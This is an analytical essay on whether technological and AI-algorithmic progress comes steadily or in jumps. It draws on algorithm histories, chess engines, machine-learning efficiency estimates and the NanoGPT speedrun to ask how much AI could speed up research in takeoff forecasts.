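These yearly averages don't show whether progress came gradually or in sudden jumps. One family of algorithms solves the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum.

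| Date of the method | Steps for a list of n numbers | Speedup over the previous method for a million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | |
| By 1979 | n² | 1,000,000 |
| By 1979 | n log n | about 50,000 |
| 1982 | n | about 20 |

The last method is a trillion times faster than the first. This is an average improvement of 90% a year from 1977 to 2020, but all of it came in the first five years. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any method has to read each number at least once.

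Long waits are typical even where improvement is possible. Sherry and Thompson calculate that a family whose best algorithm needed n³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n², or an average wait of about 65 years. Progress has also slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families then known. This may be because some families have reached their theoretical limit, the easy ideas have run out, or researchers have turned to approximate methods.

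The study probably overstates how much algorithmic progress comes in jumps, because it leaves out most gradual work. It doesn't count making an existing method run twice as fast or adapting it to run on many processors at once. Sherry and Thompson checked that newer methods don't usually have hidden drawbacks that cancel out their advantage, so the large jumps are real. But their data don't show how much steady tuning took place between those jumps.

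Progress in matrix multiplication came in large jumps and then almost stopped. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and researchers measure progress by the lowest exponent they can prove is possible. According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated* (2026), the record was 2.8074 in 1969, 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.371339 in 2024, which still stood in August 2026. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer itself has n² entries.

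| Period | Fall in the exponent | Share of the remaining distance to 2 | Reduction in steps for tables with a million rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 1990 | 0.432 | 53% | by a factor of 390 |
| 1990 to 2024 | 0.004 | 1.1% | by a factor of 1.06 |

The last column ignores fixed overheads, which are so large for the best methods that nobody uses those methods in practice. The series therefore reflects mathematical insight more than useful gains in speed.

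The chess program Stockfish has improved much more evenly. In the series METR uses, a third party runs 20,000 games between each development version and one fixed opponent, all on the same machine, so better hardware can't contribute to the gains. From 2013 to 2026 the program gained about 675 points of Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, or about 50 a year. A player with a 50-point advantage should score 57% against the weaker player, and one with a 675-point advantage should score 98%.

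Stockfish went through something like a change of paradigm in this period. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, which it had previously done with hand-written rules. This brought roughly 80 to 100 points at once, equal to about two years of average progress but only about an eighth of the total gain.

Steady progress of this kind may not last. METR cites a 2013 survey in which some algorithms for mixed-integer programming, a method for problems such as scheduling, had roughly doubled in speed every year. Between 2022 and 2025, four annual releases of Gurobi, a commercial program for the same kind of problem, made it only about 1.4 times faster in total.

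### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

Many technologies outside computing have improved along regular curves. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared several forecasting rules using data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while Wright's law says that it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the two were hard to tell apart because production also tended to grow exponentially.

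The difference matters for takeoff forecasts. If Wright's law is closer to the truth, costs fell steadily over time only because production kept growing. Had production levelled off, each further reduction in cost would have taken longer than the last. Similarly, research progress that is linear in time while staff and compute are growing may not be linear when both are fixed.

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) examined how reliable such trends are, using data on 53 technologies. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year adds an average improvement and a random shock to the level reached the year before. Suppose a technology improves by an average of 10% a year on a logarithmic scale, and independent shocks typically add or subtract 10 percentage points. A single year could easily bring no progress or twice the usual amount. Over 25 years, however, the shocks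 would typically add up to about 50 points, compared with 250 points of average improvement. If the average rate doesn't change, a year of progress is therefore a fairly good unit for measuring progress over a generation, though a poor one for measuring it over a single year.

These curves are less informative about research alone than the algorithm series, because bigger factories and cheaper materials also lower costs. The data also over-represent technologies that stayed in production for a long time.

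AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searched for exceptions to smooth progress. It covers 38 trends, most of which the researchers chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Kokotajlo was one of its four main authors. The investigation measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, which is essentially the unit that takeoff forecasters use. In its example, a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, so the jump is worth 95 years.

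They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of the trends, 39 of them at least a century. Many of the jumps followed a trend too irregular to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century from a clear trend. These included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which carried a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of the trend, and nuclear weapons, which advanced explosive power per unit of weight by about 7,000 years' worth of progress.

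Large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of progress in an average trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because of how the researchers chose the trends. They found such a jump in 32% of their trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 4 of 50 technologies, or 8%, had a discontinuity, and its author thinks even that may be too high.

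The size of a jump also depends on the trend a researcher extrapolates. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve, as warship size seemed to be in that period.

Some sudden jumps in one measure came from gradual improvement in another. Aircraft gained speed and range for years after 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane first made the trip nonstop, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone tracking the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted the jump. An AI system's usefulness for research might also rise suddenly once its steadily improving reliability passes some threshold.

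Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the time of at least one such change. For example, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a ceramic discovered in 1987 broke the record, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a breakthrough should revise their estimate of the future rate of progress as well as the current level.

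### How jumps can add up to a smooth trend

A whole field can progress steadily while its parts progress very unevenly. Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, observes that technology contributes fairly steadily to economic growth, even though change within individual sectors is often highly discontinuous. Methods of producing a good may hardly change for decades or even centuries before a breakthrough replaces them.

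To see how the unevenness disappears, suppose a technology has many independent parts, each with a 5% chance of an advance per year, and all advances are worth the same.

| Number of parts | Average advances per year | Typical deviation from the average | Chance of a year with no advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 440% | 95% |
| 25 | 1.25 | 87% | 28% |
| 100 | 5 | 44% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 20 | 22% | practically 0 |

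Each part advances once every 20 years on average, but the technology with 400 parts improves every year at a fairly steady rate. Quadrupling the number of parts halves the typical percentage deviation from that rate.

This works only if no single advance is worth much more than the others. Suppose that in the technology with 400 parts, one advance in a hundred is worth a hundred ordinary ones. These rare advances supply about half of all progress and arrive about once every five years. A forecaster who observed four years without one would estimate the average rate of progress at about half its true value.

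It also matters whether the gains add up. If a technology is limited by its weakest part, improving the other parts brings no benefit until someone improves that one. Ayres's clockmakers faced this limit until good spring steel became available.

### Which record resembles AI research

The chess engine Stockfish is probably the best comparison for progress within existing methods. Its developers make many small changes, test each one and keep those that help. A leading AI company similarly gains from many separate improvements to data, training and model design. The *AI 2027* simulation assumes this kind of steady accumulation when it treats all human-only days as equal.

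The comparison is weaker for the later steps of the takeoff, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect to require 19 and 95 years of human-only work. Over periods that long, the historical trends often changed pace. For example, a forecaster in 1990 who extended the average pace of the previous 21 years would have expected the matrix multiplication exponent to reach its lower limit of 2 by about 2008. At the average pace since 1990, reaching 2 would take another 3,000 years. If AI made such research 100 times faster, the takeoff step would take about two months by the first estimate and 30 years by the second.

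A multiplier can still shorten the search for a rare idea, but the length of the search remains uncertain. Suppose people working without AI would take 20 years on average to find the idea, with the same chance of finding it in each year they search. With a multiplier of 25, the average wait is about ten months, but there is a 10% chance that it lasts more than 22 months. If the idea depends on something AI doesn't speed up, such as new hardware, the multiplier won't shorten the wait.

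### The dispute over AI

Forecasters disagree about whether AI would become much more capable through many small improvements or through a few decisive ideas. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, debated the question at length in 2008.

Hanson argues that in most fields, most of the value of innovation comes from many modest advances, and he sees no good reason to expect AI to be different. On this view, a capable AI system needs many tools and a lot of knowledge, so no single insight should put one team far ahead of the rest. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on his blog, suggests that software might improve as regularly as chips because researchers need better hardware to explore most of their ideas for better algorithms, even though there may always be plenty of decent ones. If this is right, algorithms that run on many processors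 at once should keep improving at their old pace, while progress on those that must work one step at a time should slow along with progress in the hardware they need. This would be another reason to expect a shortage of experiment compute to limit the progress multiplier.

A fair reply to Hanson is that an average over many fields is a poor guide to any one of them. Sherry and Thompson's median algorithm family improved at a respectable rate, but most families improved much faster or much slower. Explosives had also improved gradually for about a thousand years before physicists discovered nuclear fission, and no one could have used that trend to predict what followed.

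Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition should make AI progress gradual. If a very capable AI system would be extremely valuable, a slightly worse one should be valuable too, so companies will try to build it first. He expects large jumps mainly in areas where few people were trying hard. The AI Impacts data give this some support. Features that are rarely the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess strength and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years, although the image recognition data covered only a few years.

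Nuclear weapons are again hard to reconcile with Christiano's argument, because governments cared a great deal about explosives and progress still jumped. A chain reaction requires a critical mass of material, so nobody could have built a slightly worse atomic bomb first. Early uncertainty about whether a bomb was possible also kept investment low until shortly before the jump. The argument is weaker if capable AI has a similar threshold, or if most companies are investing in a different approach from the one that succeeds.

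Yudkowsky thinks AI may well have such a breakthrough. His best-known evidence is human evolution. Human brains are only about three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same general structure, but humans build cities and spacecraft, so a modest number of changes must have made an enormous difference to what brains can achieve.

Christiano has a good answer to the argument that human evolution is evidence for a sudden jump in AI ability. Evolution was selecting chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for their ability to develop technology, so nothing pushed that ability to improve gradually. AI companies do try to make each model more useful than the last. The evolutionary record shows that small changes in design can produce a jump in practical ability, but it is weak evidence that a jump will occur when thousands of engineers are working directly on that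 ability.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, believes that human intelligence comes largely from a fairly simple learning algorithm that today's AI systems lack. He guesses that once an approach of this kind begins to do anything impressive, researchers will need at most about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. A team of 100 could finish that work in less than four months without any help from AI.

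The history of optimisation is evidence against such a short gap. New technologies usually start out crude, and Ayres points out that even the Wright brothers' successful aeroplane was many years from being a marketable product. Byrnes can reply that a new AI method would start with advantages the Wright brothers lacked, including huge stocks of chips and mature software tools. These could shorten refinement considerably, but very few of the technologies discussed here matured within months of their first success.

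If Hanson and Christiano are right, a forecaster can estimate most of the timetable from the amount of remaining research and the multiplier. If Byrnes is right, the multiplier mainly affects how soon someone finds the missing idea, and a forecaster can learn little from past rates of improvement about how long that search would take without AI.

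## Breakthroughs and optimisation in machine learning

The first careful measurements of AI software seemed to fit Hanson's picture of many modest advances. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much computation successive image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. By 2019 this had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 15 or 16 months.

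Anson Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models in 2024. They used data on hundreds of models to fit a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its date. By this formula, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose almost threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, which implies a halving time of nine months.

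The steadiness of this second trend was assumed rather than measured. Ho explains in the Epoch AI essay on software progress that his formula made efficiency grow exponentially and depend only on time. Fitting it could have produced the same smooth curve for a decade of small improvements as for a decade with one enormous jump. The average rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

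### Why newer estimates disagree

The same essay collects later estimates, all from 2025, by Aaron Scher, by Parker Whitfill and two colleagues, and by Ho's group. These estimates mostly concern pretraining.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Mainly a statistical model |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2 to 40 | Statistical model |
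| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20 | 7 to 40 | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 | Comparison of similar models |
| Scher | 16 (overall guess 20) | 2 to 200 | Trend lines |

At 3 a year, a tenfold gain takes 25 months. At 20 a year it takes nine.

A researcher draws a trend line by choosing a level of capability, finding models that reach it with less and less compute, and measuring how quickly the compute needed falls. Few models match any one level, so relying on a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving at that pace for a year, it would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

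Statistical models depend less on any single pair but need stronger assumptions. Ho's model assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time. If the companies that buy the most compute also have the best software, the model can't properly separate the effects of compute and software. Whitfill argues that the true growth rate could be as low as one ninth of Ho's estimate.

The estimates also differ in what they count. The 2024 study leaves out improvements after pretraining, and the others capture them only partly, because companies publish little about the compute they spend on that stage. Distillation can inflate the estimates. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT model with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Companies also train their models to do well on the benchmarks that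 researchers use to measure progress.

Even when estimates agree, the agreement can be accidental. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes lists three estimates that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months: an Epoch AI figure for training compute, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the prices of open models. They measure different quantities, so their agreement is weak evidence for any of them.

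A simpler reason to doubt the high estimates is Ho's observation that the algorithms of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look all that different. The models came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain per year would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

### Removing the innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by experiment. They took a small modern transformer and swapped its parts for older versions: the activation function, the method for tracking word order, the normalisation steps that keep the model's internal values in range, the schedule for the size of learning steps, and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model during training). After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single swap doubled the compute needed, and several barely changed it.

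They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017. Together, the tested changes, including the move to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the gains from each change would have given 21.7. The gains overlap, much as the effects of AI assistance did in the interviews behind the *AI 2027* multipliers.

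The team then added published estimates for three improvements it had not tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, gave a gain of about 2 times, better data about 3 times, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6 times. This brought the total gain to 76 times, still 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

Most of the difference seems to come from scale. The researchers trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers without the refinements made after 2017, each in a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The modern transformer's lead over the retro version, by contrast, hardly changed with scale. The later refinements therefore gave about the same saving at every scale, while the saving from the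 transformer itself grew with compute.

A second scale-dependent change concerned how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Until 2022 a widely cited rule favoured making models larger over training them on more text. The "Chinchilla" study showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the older rule reduced efficiency slightly in small runs and more in large ones, assuming developers followed it.

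They then extended these results to about 10^22 arithmetic operations, the scale of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column shows each share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| The Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6 | 12% |
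| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

On these figures, two changes accounted for 88% of the progress over eleven years, and the gap to Ho's 22,000 shrinks to a factor of 6.5. Better data, unmeasured innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the remaining gap.

The study's weak point is that the figure of 352 is extrapolated from tiny models. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, and the study applies their trend to training runs about 100,000 times as large. The two big changes still supply most of the gain if the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes is 25% larger or smaller than measured. But few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models and other gains from post-training.

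### How one breakthrough can look like a steady trend

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, measured progress can continue for years after the idea itself. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with no new ideas, and changes only the compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate. Measured against an LSTM, its software becomes 63% more efficient each year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, its efficiency advantage stays at twofold, so its rate of progress is zero.

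By the same arithmetic, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 2.2. Compute grew smoothly, so measured software efficiency did too, even though most of the gain came from a single invention. Calendar time was therefore partly a proxy for how many chips companies had bought.

For small training runs of 10^16 operations, software may have improved only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3-fold a year, while hardware following Moore's law improves about 32-fold in a decade.

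A constant "rate of algorithmic progress" therefore has no meaning until a researcher specifies the starting algorithm and the amount of compute. It is also a mistake to apply the historical rate to a company with a fixed stock of chips, because the company keeps whatever advantage its present scale gives it but can't gain more by growing. Any further progress has to come from better data or new methods, and methods that help only at larger scales would do it little good.

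However, scale can't be the whole explanation. Ho points out that models improved considerably in the year before his essay though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

### How much came from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argued from experience that much of the progress forecasters attribute to algorithms comes from data. Patel and Han tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one publicly known recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and collections, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

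Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe to a 3.7-fold increase. Together, the newest text and recipe gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This is well below the 44-fold gain expected if the two separate gains multiplied.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design was unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and tests on small models don't measure this benefit. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, so better selection will eventually stop producing gains.

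Hans Gundlach is more sceptical in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). Modern replications of the smallest GPT-2 model match its score on one benchmark with about a tenth of its training text. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on a small collection that it repeated many times, and a larger collection of equal quality would have saved much of the same compute. Gundlach attributes only a factor of 2 to 4 to better text, and the rest to better use of it. He still accepts that data may be the main factor on specialised benchmarks, such as those for advanced mathematics.

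Improvements in training data are hard to classify as either breakthroughs or optimisations. Filtering web pages slightly better every year is clearly gradual work, but the discovery that one model can be trained on another's output is closer to a new principle.

### A research process on the public record

The NanoGPT speedrun shows in much finer detail how research advances. In this public competition, contributors try to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Everyone uses the same training text and hardware (eight H100 chips), and every record comes with its code and an explanation. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

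METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to classify each record by the depth of its main idea. A shallow record might change a setting or install a newer software library, while a moderate one adapts a known method in a way that takes real expertise. A deep record has a novel or unexpected idea, and a breakthrough is a new contribution that other researchers widely adopt. Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, and deep and breakthrough records contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

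METR also traced where the ideas came from.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | A faster software library for attention, a core operation of the transformer | 6.7 |
| Adapted from earlier work | Shortcut connections from an image-processing network | 3.0 |
| Invented during the competition | Muon, a new optimiser | 1.6 |

Inventions supplied only about a seventh of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Deep ideas appeared late as well as early, so progress was not simply one breakthrough followed by polishing.

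These figures understate how much progress in the competition depends on inventive work. One record made training 30% faster by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released library. METR counts this as a fairly simple change because the contributor mainly had to switch to the new library, but writing that library took sophisticated work by other people. Shallow steps in one project can depend on deep ones elsewhere, so a company that automated only the shallow steps would still have to wait for the libraries and papers that make them possible.

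A later analysis by METR found that progress was uneven. In 2024 it mostly consisted of catching up with published research, then it nearly stopped from January to August 2025, and it has been regular again since September 2025. It is hard to treat a month as a stable unit of progress when there was almost none for eight months on fixed hardware, although volunteers may have lost interest for a while.

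The average pace also depends on the start date. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach spreads nearly the same gain over 2019 to 2026, because the competition began with a model much like the original GPT-2, and gets 1.6-fold a year. The first contributors were quickly adopting improvements that the whole field had taken years to discover.

Small models don't show everything that matters at a large scale. Muon did transfer to large models, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. But Keller Jordan, the competition's founder, says that some of the other tricks probably won't transfer. Gundlach finds no record whose benefit clearly grows with compute as the transformer's does. The rules also fix the model's approximate size and its data. The competition is therefore a good record of optimisation, but it could easily miss the kind of change that dominates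 Gundlach's larger study.

### Reasoning models as a step

The reasoning models that arrived in 2024 look more like a breakthrough. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early ones improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though they cost more to run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. If the usual gain is threefold per year, a tenfold gain would be about two years of progress at once.

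In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI preferred separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models. It also tested whether the change was sudden or gradual by fitting eight kinds of curve to data beginning around 2023, including a straight line, a line with a bend, an exponential curve and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. This method favours curves that predict new data well over those that only fit known data closely.

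On the three measures that showed acceleration, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved faster. This matches Grace's observation that a jump in a technology often comes with a lasting change in its growth rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results. The acceleration may therefore be much smaller for other kinds of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change.

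Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well as the two straight lines, but they lead to different forecasts. The lines imply that progress will stay at the new, faster pace until something else changes, while the curves imply that it will keep speeding up without another breakthrough. Reasoning models arrived alongside more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the data can't show which of these caused the step.

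thezvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step at Claude Mythos, but its internal models point to a steeper trend. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks a breakthrough may have started the company's recent speedup but can't explain why it has lasted.

### Lambert's case for many small gains

Nathan Lambert, who has helped develop the open Tülu models, objects to treating such rises as leaps in intelligence. In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 reply to *AI 2027* published in Interconnects, he argues that scores rise quickly because companies choose a benchmark and work directly on improving their results. They can't train on the test questions, but they pay for new data that looks practically identical. A steep curve on one test then reflects many targeted improvements, and raising scores on the next test requires a new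 set of them.

Lambert describes data work as the messy foundation of algorithmic progress. Researchers look through examples, develop intuitions and sometimes bet a large training run on a hunch. While developing Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find rather than a gain anyone could have reached by steadily improving a score.

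Lambert concludes from this that AI won't speed up research nearly as much as *AI 2027* supposes. Multipliers of that size would require research to depend almost entirely on implementing ideas and using compute efficiently. AI may become very good at both, since each gives a clear signal of success. But he doubts that AI would have had the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3 or to scale up reinforcement learning for o1. He thus accepts that a few decisive ideas matter, and expects AI to help mainly with the work between them.

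He wrote that capabilities in the areas researchers measure were still improving but not accelerating. Epoch AI has since found acceleration on three measures, which weakens that part of his case. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML, the exception, fits his point that models improve where companies direct their efforts.

His argument about data is also open to challenge. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find by training on different selections of text and seeing which works best. If so, data work could speed up a great deal. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it. Greenblatt's point seems strongest for filtering text, where an experiment gives a clear score, and weakest for lucky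 finds like the one in Tülu 3.

### Which kind of progress AI speeds up

AI systems can already do a lot of optimisation when they have a score to improve. On PostTrainBench, an AI agent tries to improve an open model by training it further. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that Locus, a research system from the company Intology, scored 44.7% and beat the human baseline when given a very large amount of compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's system post-trained the smaller model from a rather vague instruction. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

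AI has contributed to few public NanoGPT records so far. Four of the 77 that METR classified credit an AI system together with a person, and METR had counted a fifth such record by August 2026. None of the four contained a deep idea, but neither did most recent human records, so METR warns against concluding that AI has shallower ideas than people. One of the AI systems, Station, noticed that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had overlooked for months.

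METR's August analysis found no clear acceleration in any of seven public records of optimisation, including NanoGPT, Stockfish and matrix multiplication. An AI system cut the 2.59-second record for training an image classifier by about 23%, but an improvement of that size is not unusual for that series. METR finds the lack of acceleration somewhat puzzling, given the many announcements of AI-made improvements. Companies may be keeping their best results secret, or people may have spent far more on using AI to search for security flaws, where discoveries have risen sharply. Unacknowledged AI help may also explain the speedrun's recovery since late 2025.

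A benchmark of 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning tests invention more directly. In each task, an agent must improve one component of a system or algorithm and show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales. Current agents are far from reliably beating methods that people designed, and they find engineering-style tuning easier than inventing a new method.

Other trials suggest the same. Prime Intellect had several models work on the optimiser in a NanoGPT task without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. The best improved on the baseline, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind their best results all resembled published ones.

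*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) reports a test in which agents were given the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for models and compute. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents failed less because they lacked ideas than because they gave up on them too early.

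A general inability to think of anything new can't explain these results, because in 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem from 1939. A mathematician can check a counterexample without running an experiment, whereas a new training method may look useless until someone has tuned it and tried it at scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of the most valuable methods might even reduce performance in small runs. An AI system that drops an idea after one poor result would miss these methods.

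The difference matters because a multiplier measured during a period of optimisation may not last. As an extreme case, suppose that a breakthrough arrives every six years and unaided researchers take four years to refine it. AI then makes refinement ten times as fast but doesn't help to find the next breakthrough. A company using this AI finishes the refinement in about five months, then waits more than five and a half years for the next breakthrough. Its multiplier is 10 during those five months, but at the end of the six years it has made no more progress than it would have without AI. If AI also halved the time to the next breakthrough, the company would complete two cycles in six years, for an average multiplier of 2.

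## Why past progress gives only a loose estimate of the multiplier

It is more realistic to assume that breakthroughs come at random, at a steady average rate, than that one comes exactly every six years. Economists have made this assumption for decades. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 growth model, innovations arrive at random, each raises productivity by the same factor, and they come more often on average when more people do research. On a logarithmic scale, progress in this model is linear in time on average but uneven in practice. The multiplier also has a simple meaning, because if AI makes the search five times as fast, breakthroughs come five times as often on average.

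### Counting rare events

To use such a model, a forecaster has to estimate the rate from very few events. Suppose a field has had four breakthroughs in ten years. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.1 to 10.2 a decade, because luck could have produced four breakthroughs from a much lower or higher rate. Without AI, the next four would take an average of 37 years at the lowest of these rates and 4 years at the highest. Even if the forecaster knew that the multiplier was exactly 5, the estimate would still range from nine months to seven years on average.

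The record in machine learning may contain fewer events than that. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes accounted for most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. Two events in eleven years are consistent with any rate from 0.2 to 6.6 events per decade.

A year without a breakthrough is weak evidence about whether AI has sped up research. At four breakthroughs a decade, the chance of such a year is 67%, and if AI had doubled the rate, it would still be 45%. A run of successes isn't much more informative. If two breakthroughs came in the first two years of AI assistance, the pace would seem to have risen 2.5-fold, but the 95% interval for the true ratio would be 0.2 to 17.

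Counting smaller advances narrows the interval. With 77 events, the number of records in the NanoGPT speedrun, the uncertainty shrinks to about a quarter in either direction. But these records mostly measure how fast optimisation goes. The calculation also assumes that a slow month doesn't make the next one more likely to be slow, which is hard to believe because the speedrun nearly stalled for eight months.

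*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways to include luck in an equation for research. In one, every unit of effort has its own luck, so a larger effort produces steadier progress. In another, everyone working at the same time shares the same luck, so a larger workforce gains a lot in a good year and little in a bad one. The choice of version substantially changed the results. Shared luck may better describe a company that runs thousands of copies of one AI system, since the copies are likely to pursue similar ideas.

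### When AI speeds up only optimisation

A multiplier measured during optimisation can be far above the average for a whole cycle, as in the six-year example. The size of the gap depends partly on what researchers do with the time AI saves them. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose research runs in four-year cycles. In the first year a breakthrough brings 4 units of progress, and over the next three years optimisation brings 6 more, at 2 a year. Throughout the cycle, a quarter of the researchers look for the next breakthrough, which takes them four years to find. AI then makes optimisation three times as fast but doesn't help with the search.

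| End of year | Total progress without AI | Total progress with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

In the second year the company makes 6 units of progress instead of 2, so its multiplier is 3. Over the whole cycle it makes 10 units either way, so its multiplier is 1. A forecaster who measured the multiplier in the second year would expect the next twelve years of human-only work to take four years, but it would take all twelve. One who measured it in the first year would underestimate the progress about to come.

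The result changes if the researchers whom AI has freed from optimisation join the search. The search team would then become four times as large at the end of the second year, with half of its work left.

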